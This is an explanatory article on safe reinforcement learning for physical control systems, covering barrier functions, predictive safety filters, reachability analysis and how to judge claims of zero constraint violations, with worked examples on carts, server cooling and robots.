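Adding slack can make this worse. *Quadratic Programming for Continuous Control of Safety-Critical Multi-Agent Systems Under Uncertainty* (2022) gives an example in which wider safety margins around two obstacles leave a moving agent with no permitted action. Similarly, a cooling plant's fan might have to run at 58% or more to keep the servers cool, and at 62% or less to keep the air pressure within its limit. Adding slack worth three percentage points of fan speed to each limit raises the minimum to 61% and lowers the maximum to 59%, so the program has no solution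 even though 60% is safe.

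## Corrections that look several steps ahead

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues predicts only the next reading, so it needs a safety margin whenever an action takes longer than one step to have its full effect. Control engineers use other corrections that account for later effects. Control barrier functions limit how fast the system may approach danger, predictive safety filters plan a route back to safety, and reachability analysis calculates every state that an action could lead to. All three keep the system inside a control-invariant set, but they need a better model than the safety layer does.

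### Slowing down near the limit

A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive while the system is in its safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use the same model as Ray and colleagues, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The controller may take an action u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice for α is a constant rate times h. The system may then move towards the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the boundary h may not fall at all.

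Suppose that a robot's action sets its speed directly, and let h be its distance from a wall. If the robot approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v. At a distance of 0.3 metres, with a rate of 2 per second, the condition is

−v ≥ −2 × 0.3, so v ≤ 0.6 metres per second.

At 0.1 metres from the wall, the robot may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Even if it always moves as fast as the condition allows, it never reaches the wall, because its remaining distance halves about every 0.35 seconds.

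Krasowski and colleagues print the condition without the minus sign, which must be a misprint. Without the sign, the robot at 0.3 metres would have to back away at 0.6 metres per second or more. An older version of the condition required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. That keeps the robot safe but never lets it move closer to the wall.

The condition assumes that the controller reacts continuously. A robot 0.3 metres from the wall that keeps moving at 0.6 metres per second touches it after half a second, so in this example the time between actions has to be shorter than 1 divided by the rate.

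The controller replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest action that satisfies the condition. Finding that action is a quadratic program like the one in the safety layer, and it also has a short formula when there is a single constraint and no limits on the action. Unlike the safety layer's model, the controller's model includes f(x), which describes how the system moves by itself.

### A barrier for the cart

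The cart's action is a force, which doesn't appear in ḣ = −v because it changes the speed and not the position. Ames and colleagues handle such systems by applying the condition more than once. With a rate of 2, the first application requires v ≤ 2x, where x is the distance from the wall. The second treats the remaining margin, 2x − v, as a new barrier function. If a is the cart's acceleration towards the wall, this gives

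a ≤ 4x − 4v.

At 0.5 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the cart has to brake at 1.2 m/s² or more. Its brakes can provide 2 m/s², which is always enough if its top speed is 1 metre per second. If the cart could reach 2 metres per second, the formula might require 4 m/s², so an engineer has to compare the braking the barrier requires with what the equipment can do.

This barrier keeps the cart at least half a metre from the wall at top speed, although it can stop in a quarter of a metre. Ames and colleagues also describe a way to build a less cautious one from a known evasive manoeuvre. The value of h is the smallest margin that the system would have if it started the manoeuvre now. For a cart that brakes at b = 2 m/s², this is

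h = x − v²/(2b), with ḣ = −v − va/b.

At 0.4 metres and 1 metre per second, h is 0.15, and a rate of 2 requires braking at 1.4 m/s² or more. Full braking keeps h constant, so at least one action is always permitted.

The correction remains quick to calculate on large systems, but finding h can be very hard. The cart's manoeuvre has a simple formula, but for most systems an engineer would have to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how its smallest margin changes with each state variable, which becomes slow as the number of variables grows. Computers can also search for h automatically if the model consists of polynomials. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the time needed to construct a barrier function may grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and that moving obstacles make it harder to construct one.

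The condition also has to account for disturbances. If wind can push the robot towards the wall at up to 0.1 metres per second, its permitted speed at 0.3 metres falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A controller that ignores the wind could let the robot drift up to 5 centimetres past the line. Ames and colleagues point out that the condition drives a system back towards the safe set if noise pushes it out. This correction comes after the violation, so an operator who can't accept any violation has to allow for the wind beforehand or draw the line 5 centimetres further from the wall.

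Barrier functions have run on real equipment. Ames and colleagues describe a small wheeled robot that stayed in its lane and kept a safe distance from the robot in front. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies barrier functions to a full-size aircraft, the VISTA F-16 jet.

### Planning a way back

A predictive safety filter accepts an action only if it can find a complete plan that starts with the action and ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed theirs to work with any reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step it works as follows:

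1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a sequence of N actions that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in a terminal set, from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. If several sequences qualify, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal.
4. The plant carries out only that first action, and the process starts again.

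The terminal set is usually control-invariant. For the cart, it could contain every state in which the cart is stationary and away from the wall. For the server room, it could be a range of temperatures that the old controller is known to maintain.

The search can fail even if the previous one succeeded. The filter then repeats it with a plan one step shorter. If the model is exact, this shorter search always has a solution, because the rest of the last valid plan still leads to the terminal set. If the full-length searches keep failing, the system follows shorter and shorter plans until it reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over. If the solver runs out of time, the system can follow the stored plan. The system is therefore safe at every step, provided that the first search succeeds.

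The filter doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set, but a short plan can make it overcautious. Suppose the cart acts every 0.1 seconds, brakes at up to 2 m/s², and must be stationary at the end of a five-step plan. After the first action, it has four steps left, in which it can slow down by at most 0.8 m/s, so the filter never lets it go faster than 0.8 m/s, even if the wall is 10 metres away. Longer plans allow higher speeds but take more computation.

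The number of unknowns is the number of settings times the number of steps, so the search grows much more slowly than a grid of all possible actions. A plant with 12 settings and a six-step plan has 72 unknowns. With a nonlinear model, the search may still be slow or miss a valid plan. According to Krasowski and colleagues, versions that allow for disturbances are often limited to linear models on fast systems. A cooling plant with five minutes per action has more time for the computation. Krasowski and colleagues also know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when obstacles move, because the terminal set may then change over time.

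### Leaving room for model errors

When the model isn't exact, the system drifts away from the stored plan, which may then no longer be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore plan against limits that are tighter than the real ones, and they tighten them further with each step of the plan because errors accumulate. The filter also avoids states and actions for which the model is too uncertain.

One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. The initial data covered only the region around its lowest position. The terminal set was easy to find there, since a pendulum hanging almost still stays within its limits if the motor applies no torque. Each plan had 20 steps, and the tightening reduced the 185° limit to about 181° for the first predicted step and about 118° for the nineteenth. The pendulum could therefore approach the top only if the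 filter also had a plan for bringing it back down.

The pendulum reached the top after eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit. Without the filter, the same learning algorithm broke the limits. The filter changed fewer actions as the model improved. This is a good demonstration of learning that is safe from the first action, but it covers only one simulated system with two state variables.

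The method guarantees, with a probability the designer chooses, that the system stays within its limits at all times. This requires a bound on the model's error that also holds at all times with that probability. The theorem establishes that a small enough error is safe for any given tightening, but it doesn't specify how small. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the values for the pendulum by running random simulations, so the reliability of those values depends partly on whether the simulations included the dangerous cases.

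Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge in a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), that small deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, and they prove that it brings the system back to states where the original filter works. Like the soft constraints of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, this helps the system recover from a violation but can't undo it. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends the approach to neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty.

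### Enclosing every possible next state

Reachability analysis replaces the single predicted state with a set that contains every state the system could reach, given the action, measurement errors and disturbances. If this whole set lies inside a control-invariant set, the action is safe. The predicted set may be larger than necessary, which makes the check stricter, but it must include every state the system could reach.

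Krasowski and colleagues describe the possible next states with a zonotope, the shape behind the generator mask, here with one generator for each source of uncertainty. If the control-invariant set consists of the states s with Cs ≤ q, a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G is inside it when

Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q,

where |CG|1 adds up the sizes of the generators' effects on each limit. The program therefore needs one short sum per limit and doesn't have to test individual states.

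Suppose that engineers have shown that the server room can stay below 27 °C from any state in which

T + 5r ≤ 27,

where T is the temperature and r is how fast it is rising, in °C per minute. After a proposed action, the model predicts T = 26 and r = 0.1, which gives 26.5. The thermometer can be wrong by 0.1 °C. An unexpected change in server load could add 0.1 to T and 0.04 to r, or 0.3 to the sum. The worst case is 26.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 26.9, so the action passes. If the load could change by twice as much, the worst case would be 27.2 and the action would fail, although the central prediction is the same.

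The check needs a model with a hard bound on every effect the model leaves out. A normally distributed disturbance has no largest value, so an engineer has to choose a bound, and the guarantee doesn't cover disturbances beyond it. If the program predicts several steps ahead without accounting for how the controller would respond, the enclosure of possible states grows. An error of 0.3 °C per step can add up to 1.8 °C after six steps, and the check may then reject every action.

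### Large systems and simpler models

How much computation reachability analysis needs depends on the method. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assumes the worst-case disturbance and calculates the best response from every state. It can handle safe sets of any shape, but the standard version works on a grid. With 100 points per state variable, four variables need 100 million points and six need a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2018 review that puts the practical limit at about four variables. The computation grows much more slowly with methods that use zonotopes or similar shapes, but these methods can't represent every safe set.

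The four-variable limit no longer applies to every method. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) cites papers from 2025 and 2026 that use neural networks to scale the calculation to larger systems. But a network's answer is approximate, so the guarantee is weaker unless someone bounds the network's error.

Another option is to simplify the system and work out how much safety the simplification costs. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, do this for a quadrotor. Its tilt affects its position, but its position doesn't affect its tilt. They train a policy on a model that treats the tilt as something the agent can set directly. On the full quadrotor, an ordinary controller then makes the real tilt follow the agent's choice. The probability of staying safe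 for the whole run is at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here δ bounds the chance of failure on the simple model, L measures how strongly a tilt error affects the motion, e₀ is the initial tilt error, and D bounds the total change in the requested tilt. The constants α and β describe the tilt controller and are smaller when the controller is better.

If δ = 0.01, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.01, β = 0.2, D = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the probability of staying safe is at least 96.8%. But D adds up every change over the run, so a longer run usually has a larger D. With D = 5, the guarantee drops to 78.8%. The formula is more useful for a short flight than for a plant that runs all year. It also applies only to the finished policy, since the agent learns by breaking limits on the simple model.

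### The implicit safe set algorithm

Barrier functions and reachability analysis normally require equations for the system's dynamics. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) replaces these equations with a simulator that the controller can query while the robot is running. Its implicit safe set algorithm uses the safety index φ of Ma and colleagues, but allows φ to hold steady when it is above zero instead of requiring it to fall.

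Zhao and colleagues give a rule for choosing the constants so that an acceptable action always exists. With n = 1, k, the weight on the approach speed, must be at least the top speed divided by the maximum braking. For a cart with a top speed of 1 m/s and maximum braking of 2 m/s², k must be at least 0.5 seconds. At that value, the cart has to stay at least half a second's travel plus a fixed margin from the obstacle, which is almost the same as the first barrier above. An index based on distance alone doesn't work, because it left no acceptable action in one unsafe state they examined.

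To correct an action, the program searches outwards from the proposed action in several directions, taking increasingly long steps until it finds an acceptable action. It then repeatedly halves the last interval to locate the boundary, and picks the closest boundary point it found. If no direction works, it tries again from other points in the action space. Each test runs the simulator for one step, and these simulations took about 98% of the computing time. Using ten directions instead of three took about three times as long and increased the average return by about a third.

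Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm with PPO on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles and hazard zones. It had zero violations during training in every experiment, including one with a robot that had 12 action dimensions. It earned 95% ± 9% of the comparison methods' reward. Part of the small loss probably comes from avoiding hazard zones, since driving through one can save time. CPO and a Lagrangian method kept violating the constraints even with a cost limit of zero. The safety layer didn't reduce violations either, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its linear model being inaccurate for these robots.

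"Model-free" in the title means only that nobody has to write down equations. The algorithm still assumes that motion is deterministic and that a simulator or neural network predicts the next state correctly. In these experiments, the environment was a simulation that the algorithm could query, so its predictions had no modelling error. The results don't show what would happen on a real robot whose simulator is slightly wrong. Zhao and colleagues leave errors in learned models to future work.

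The proof covers mobile robots avoiding obstacles on a flat surface. It assumes that the robot can produce every combination of acceleration and turning rate within its bounds, that at most one obstacle is critical at a time, and that the time between actions approaches zero. Zhao and colleagues say these assumptions are easy to meet in practice. That may be true for a quick robot in an open space, but a robot in a narrow corridor can easily have two critical obstacles at once, and applying the method to a server room would require a new safety index and a new proof.

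### What the agent learns from corrected actions

A correction that keeps the equipment safe also changes the data the agent learns from. Suppose the policy for the cart's force is a bell curve centred on 0.5 newtons with a standard deviation of 0.3, and only forces up to 0.2 newtons are safe. About 84% of the forces it proposes are then unsafe. If the controller replaces each unsafe force with the nearest safe one, the cart pushes with exactly 0.2 newtons in all of those steps. Choosing a random safe force instead would spread them over the whole safe range, while a fallback controller would brake fully in every one.

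Krasowski and colleagues found that this concentration at the boundary also left few safe actions at the next step, and several unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the set of safe actions to almost nothing. They suggest moving the corrected action slightly inside the safe set, by a margin that the agent could learn.

The correction can also stop the policy from improving because, as with the safety layer, different unsafe proposals can become the same safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing and distinguishes two ways to set up the learning. If the algorithm treats the correction as part of the environment, many different actions have identical results. If it treats the correction as part of the policy, the gradient loses the component that points straight at the boundary.

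When the action is a single force, the gradient is zero. A small change to the proposed force doesn't change the force applied, so the agent gets no signal to move towards braking gently, even if that would earn more than pushing with 0.2 newtons. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that learning can get stuck there indefinitely. Random exploration may still find a safe action by chance, and a penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores a gradient towards the safe set.

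The learning algorithm partly determines whether the agent should record the action it proposed or the one that was executed. This choice mattered for the robot arm of Pham and colleagues. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy, which isn't true of corrected actions. Off-policy algorithms such as DQN and TD3 can learn from actions chosen in other ways, so recording the executed action suits them better.

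These methods normally keep the correction in place after training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, want a policy that is safe without it, for example because the simulator is too expensive to run during operation. They train behind the implicit safe set algorithm and give the agent an imaginary cost,

φ(after the proposed action) − φ(after the corrected action).

If the proposal would have raised the safety index to 0.10 and the correction keeps it at −0.02, the cost is 0.12. The agent learns how dangerous its proposal was without carrying it out. This cost is more informative than the size of the correction to the action, because a small change in force can matter a lot near a wall and very little elsewhere. Sun and colleagues assume that the simulator matches the robot exactly. Their theorem concerns the expected cost of the policy once training has converged,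 so removing the correction also weakens the guarantee.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor experiment was part of a benchmark that compared three ways of using the same control-invariant set. Replacement swapped each unsafe action for a random safe one, projection chose the nearest safe one, and masking mapped the full range of actions into a box of safe ones. The second simulated task was balancing an inverted pendulum, and they ran each configuration of the five learning algorithms with ten random seeds.

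The protected agents stayed safe on both tasks, while the unprotected ones still violated constraints after their learning had levelled off. The protected agents also earned more reward at the start and learned about as fast or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to explore. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and needed fewer interventions than projection.

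Penalizing each unsafe proposal helped further. Agents using either replacement or projection then earned more reward than the average unprotected agent, and the safety check intervened less often. A constant penalty was enough. Recording the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, perhaps because a random replacement is often very different from anything the policy would choose.

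Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection only if an engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter. In their experience, small numerical errors could leave projection without a solution, so it needed a backup anyway. They found that a fallback controller with a penalty was simple to build and among the best methods. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cites the benchmark's finding in favour of replacement, and notes that replacement takes little computation because the program has to find only one safe action.

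The ranking may not apply to other tasks. Both benchmark tasks reward the agent for staying near a fixed point well inside the safe set, so a random safe action does little harm and may even help by moving the system away from the boundary. A cooling plant, however, saves the most energy close to its temperature limit, so random replacement would often cool the room far more than necessary, and projection might do better. The benchmark also used a simple mask that required the safe box and the full range of actions to have the same centre. It didn't include the masks for more general shapes that Stolz and colleagues developed later.

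The safety result is less surprising than the ranking, because the simulated disturbances never exceeded the bounds used to calculate the control-invariant set. It shows that the programs worked as expected from the proof. The benchmark didn't test whether the bounds would hold on a real quadrotor.

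## Judging a claim of zero violations

Six questions help to show what a claim of zero violations is worth:

1. Which limit did the experimenters use for the count, the real one or a stricter one?
2. When did they start counting?
3. Did they count training episodes or only evaluation episodes?
4. How often did a fallback controller take over, and did the count include what happened afterwards?
5. What could have happened between time steps?
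6. Does the claim rest on a proof or on a count?

### What the experimenters counted

The operator needs a count of violations of the real limit, without any slack. Some counts include violations that never reach the equipment. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts the actions that broke a constraint before a solver corrected them. None of these actions was carried out, so a high count means many corrections by the solver but no danger to the equipment.

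Other ways of counting violations make learning look safer than it was. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports zero constraint violation during training when the algorithm ran 400 episodes per update. But it counts a policy as safe if the estimated average cost is within the limit, so some of the 400 episodes may have exceeded the limit.

The count also has to include any data collection on the real equipment, such as the 1,000 random episodes that Dalal and colleagues leave out of their plots. Pretraining in a simulator is a good way to avoid such episodes, but a lack of violations in the simulator is only weak evidence that there will be none in the first hour on the plant.

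Evaluation episodes can also miss violations, because experimenters usually turn exploration down or off for them. *CAPSULE* (2026), which tests a safe learning algorithm on simulated robots, reports results from ten evaluation episodes after each training update. These results describe the policies that training produced, but on a real robot, violations during training could also do damage.

A fallback controller can keep the violation count at zero while the agent learns very little. If the fallback took over 500 times in a month without a violation, that is good evidence that the fallback works but weak evidence that the agent has learned to avoid violations. Experimenters should therefore report takeovers as well as violations, and keep counting violations after each takeover. If the agent lets the room warm to 26.9 °C and the fallback can't stop it from reaching 27.3 °C, that is a violation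 even though the fallback was in charge at the time.

### Between time steps

Suppose the server room is at 26.9 °C at two readings five minutes apart, and the air can warm or cool by up to 0.2 °C a minute. Between the readings, the air could have warmed for two and a half minutes, reached 27.4 °C, and cooled again. A separate sensor that records more often than the controller acts would detect this.

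Acting in discrete steps can also cause violations. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the developers of a method called ATACOM, explains how. For each limit of the form k(s) ≤ 0, ATACOM adds a variable μ for the remaining margin and requires

k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0.

The combinations of state and margin that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The agent can choose only directions along the surface. If it could adjust its direction continuously, it would never leave the surface and so never break a limit.

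A real controller holds each command for a short time. Imagine a point on a circle with a radius of 1 metre that moves straight along the tangent for a distance h, then picks a new direction at right angles to the line from the centre. Each step adds h² to its squared distance from the centre, so after n steps that distance is

√(1 + nh²).

After ten steps of 10 centimetres, the point is 4.9 centimetres outside the circle. After 100 steps of 1 centimetre, it has travelled just as far but is only 0.5 centimetres outside.

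ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the system back to the surface. Its developers tested it in simulated air hockey, with a planar robot and with a Kuka arm. The violations were small, and faster control could reduce them but not eliminate them. The developers don't consider this a major problem, because real robots have noisy sensors and imperfect motors anyway. An engineer with a hard limit could add a safety margin if someone has worked out the largest possible deviation.

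The developers also acknowledge that ATACOM ensures safety only one step at a time. This may not prevent danger later, just as an animal that avoids each of several predators at every moment may still end up surrounded.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each episode has a probability p of containing a violation, and that the episodes are independent. The chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

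(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean episodes, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3%. One violation in 1,000 episodes would raise it to about 0.47%, so the difference between none and one is smaller than it looks.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no violation of any hard constraint in 5,000 evaluation episodes. This puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.06%, or about one episode in 1,700. The bound applies only to the simple terrain chosen for the test and to the limits that the designers classed as hard. The same policy exceeded a soft limit on joint deviation 6.45% of the time.

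Under the rule, strict requirements take a very large amount of data to test. The contract in the earlier example allowed a 1% chance of any violation in a year. An operator would need 300 clean years, or 300 similar plants that each ran cleanly for a year, to demonstrate this by counting alone. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 clean hours are compatible with one violation every 667 hours, or about every four weeks, even if every hour counts as an independent trial.

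Learning weakens the bound further because the policy keeps changing. The bound then applies to the average violation rate of all the policies that ran, but the operator mostly cares about the next policy. If the agent updates its policy every ten episodes, the latest policy has at most ten clean episodes behind it. Those ten episodes alone are compatible with a violation rate of 26%. (The approximation 3/n is slightly too high when n is this small.) Earlier episodes are still useful evidence if each update changes the policy only a little, but the rule of three doesn't measure how useful they are.

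Episodes are also seldom independent. An operator can learn little about a heatwave from a thousand episodes during one cool week. Simulated episodes from the same training run share a neural network and a history of updates, so a cautious researcher could count each run as a single trial. Ten runs without a violation then give an upper bound of 26% on the share of runs that contain one.

### Checking the model behind a proof

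A proof can rule out violations over millions of unobserved steps, but only if its model includes everything the real system can do. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared a valid filter with an approximate one on simulated robot tasks. There were no violations with the valid filter, while the approximate one greatly reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

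Engineers can test a model against recorded data, which is called conformance checking. In the provably safe methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey, the model predicts a set of possible next states. For each recorded step, the engineer gives the model the state and action and checks whether the next recorded state lies inside the predicted set.

Suppose the server-room model predicts 26 °C with a possible error of 0.2 °C, but the logged temperature is 26.3 °C, so the model isn't conformant. The engineer can increase the error bound to at least 0.3 °C, but then has to recalculate the control-invariant set, which will probably shrink. If the new set is empty, the engineer needs a more accurate model or better equipment.

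Krasowski and colleagues write that conformance checking can guarantee that a model includes the system's recorded behaviour. It can't guarantee this for unrecorded behaviour, so the rule of three applies again. If 1,000 independent steps all lie inside the predicted sets, up to 0.3% of future steps could still lie outside. For a plant that acts every five minutes, that is almost one step a day. Most of these steps would be harmless because the room would be well below its limit, but the proof wouldn't cover them. Engineers can do better by adding a margin based on physics, such as the largest heat load the servers can produce.

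Sensor drift can make a proof inapplicable even though the check still passes. If a thermometer drifts until it reads 0.5 °C too low, the readings before and after each step are too low by about the same amount, so the predicted change still agrees with the recorded one. The room may be at 27.3 °C when the controller reads 26.8 °C. Krasowski and colleagues note that the guarantee requires observations that are correct within known noise bounds. To verify those bounds, the operator has to calibrate the thermometer or compare it with an independent one.

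Equipment wears after the check. A fan with a worn bearing moves less air at the same setting, so a model that enclosed last year's data may not enclose this year's. Operators can repeat the check on recent data, or run a model monitor like Fulton and Platzer's if the fallback controller has enough margin to handle the worn fan.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a similar error on a simulated Kuka arm that played air hockey with ATACOM. The controller's model had the wrong maximum joint speed, between 50 and 150% of the true value. Overestimates generally led to more violations than underestimates, because the controller relied on movements that the arm couldn't make. A worn motor has the same effect, since the original model now overestimates what the motor can do.

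They also tested the effect of measurement errors on a simulated robot among ten moving obstacles that could go as fast as the robot itself. The robot reached its target in time without a collision in 90% of episodes when it knew the obstacles' exact speeds, but in only 64% when it had to calculate the speeds from noisy positions.

### A shield that looks for a way back

In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) report no violations for a shield that needs no list of limits. They assume that a system can never leave an unsafe state, so if it can return from a new state to one already known to be safe, the new state must also be safe.

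The shield first simulates each proposed action one step ahead. A planner then searches for a sequence of further actions that returns the system to its previous state. If the planner finds one, the agent may take the proposed action. Otherwise the agent draws another action from its policy, and the program aborts the episode after a maximum number of draws.

Pflueger and Everett trained agents with PPO on two simulated tasks, using ten random seeds for each method. In one task, a cart had to keep a pole within 12° of vertical, and the agent earned more reward for letting the pole lean. In the other, a robot had to reach a goal on the far side of a sinkhole. They compared their shield with two methods that learn whether an action can be undone, and with a shield given the true limits.

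| Method | Cart: episodes with a violation | Cart: reward | Robot: episodes with a violation | Robot: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 77.3% | 542 | 4.6% | 959 |
| Learned estimate of reversibility | 35.1% | 539 | 4.0% | 968 |
| Learned reset policy | 58.5% | 120 | 6.1% | 376 |
| Shield with the true limits | 0.0% | 538 | 0.0% | 782 |
| Shield that looks for a way back | 0.0% | 534 | 0.0% | 843 |

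The count is strong on the first three questions. It uses the true limits of the simulated tasks and covers training, and the shield works from the first action because it doesn't have to learn anything. On the cart, the shield prevented violations that otherwise occurred in most episodes, though the improvement looks modest on the robot, where the unshielded figure was 4.6%.

Takeovers are a bigger concern. Pflueger and Everett plot aborted episodes separately from violations, and early in training on the sinkhole task, the shield aborted many episodes. A moving robot can't just start again, so it needs a controller that can bring it to safety. Pflueger and Everett suggest that the planner's return paths could serve as a backup, but the agents in these experiments didn't have to rely on them.

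Counting zero violations also doesn't prove that violations are impossible. The argument about returning to a safe state is exact only if the system returns to that same state, but the planner accepts any state within a chosen distance of it. In a separate test with 300,000 short random runs among obstacles, the shield never approved an unsafe action at either of the two distances tried. It rejected many safe actions, about ten times as many at the smaller distance as at the larger.

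The shield also used the true dynamics of each task, so its predictions had no modelling error. The simulated systems moved in discrete steps, so no violation could occur between steps. The experiments show that the idea works with a perfect simulator, but not how often the shield would fail on a real robot.

The shield would also need changes before it could protect the server room. A room that has reached 27.5 °C can cool down again, so the planner would find a way back to a safe temperature and approve the action that overheated the room. The engineer would have to program the simulator to treat any temperature above 27 °C as permanent, but the shield was meant to work without being given that limit.

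### Evidence from physical robots

Most of the evidence for provably safe learning comes from simulation. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 works published up to 2023 and marked only six as including physical experiments. Even in those six, the agent did not necessarily learn on the hardware.

Liu and colleagues did train on hardware, using a Kuka arm that had to hit a puck into a goal. A policy trained in simulation scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of attempts on the real table, partly because the real puck moved differently. They estimated that training from scratch on the real arm would take more than 100 hours, so they continued training the policy from simulation instead. After 3,000 more episodes, which took about 24 hours, the arm scored in 71% of attempts. A conventional planning method scored in 30%.

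They describe their method as the first they know of to improve a real robot's performance while ensuring safety at every time step. The learning result is impressive, but the evidence for safety is weaker. They evaluated the method for 100 episodes after every 500 training episodes, and report that the largest violation during evaluation was "close to zero". In their simulation with an accurate model, 0.1% of episodes had a violation, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and the arm didn't follow its commands exactly. At that rate, 3,000 training episodes on the real arm would include about three with a violation, but six evaluations of 100 episodes would have a 55% chance of including none.

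Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a cautious policy from a simulator and kept that policy as a fallback. At each step, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost under the fallback. If the total reaches a fixed budget, the fallback takes over. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 3, this happens when the estimate is 2 or more.

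In five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its budget throughout. This is good evidence that learning on fast, noisy hardware can stay within a limit from the start. But the limit is on expected total cost, so it isn't a state-wise constraint. If hitting a tyre cost 1, a car with a budget of 5 could hit four tyres and still meet the limit. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states to future work. They also plot cost averaged over the five runs, and that average can be within the budget even if one run exceeds it.

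Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, trained an agent on a physical cart that balances a pole. Their controller mixes the agent's action with that of a known safe controller:

executed action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × safe action,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger increases. If the agent proposes pushing with 0.5 newtons, the safe action is braking with 1 newton, and λ is 0.4, the cart brakes gently with 0.1 newtons. The random noise in the agent's action also shrinks by 40%, so the agent explores less when it is close to danger.

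A mixture of a safe and an unsafe action can still be unsafe. If the cart had to brake with at least 0.2 newtons, a mixture that braked with 0.1 would not be enough. Cao and colleagues derive λ from a limit on the probability of an unsafe action at each step, using a linear approximation of the safety margin. The mixture therefore reduces the risk of a violation but does not eliminate it.

In other recent hardware studies, the agent had finished learning before it controlled the robot. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) transfers policies from simulation to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small drone without further training, so its guarantee for the learning process applies to learning in simulation. *FAITH* demonstrates a safety filter on the same humanoid model, but describes the demonstrations as qualitative and gives no safety statistics for them.

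In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) counted how often a real Unitree H1 humanoid broke limits on joint positions, speeds, torques and collisions. A policy trained with a safe reinforcement learning method broke these limits 10.04 times a second on its own. Adding a filter based on control barrier functions reduced this to 0.80 times a second, or 48 a minute. On a Kinova arm with seven joints, the filter eliminated the violations.
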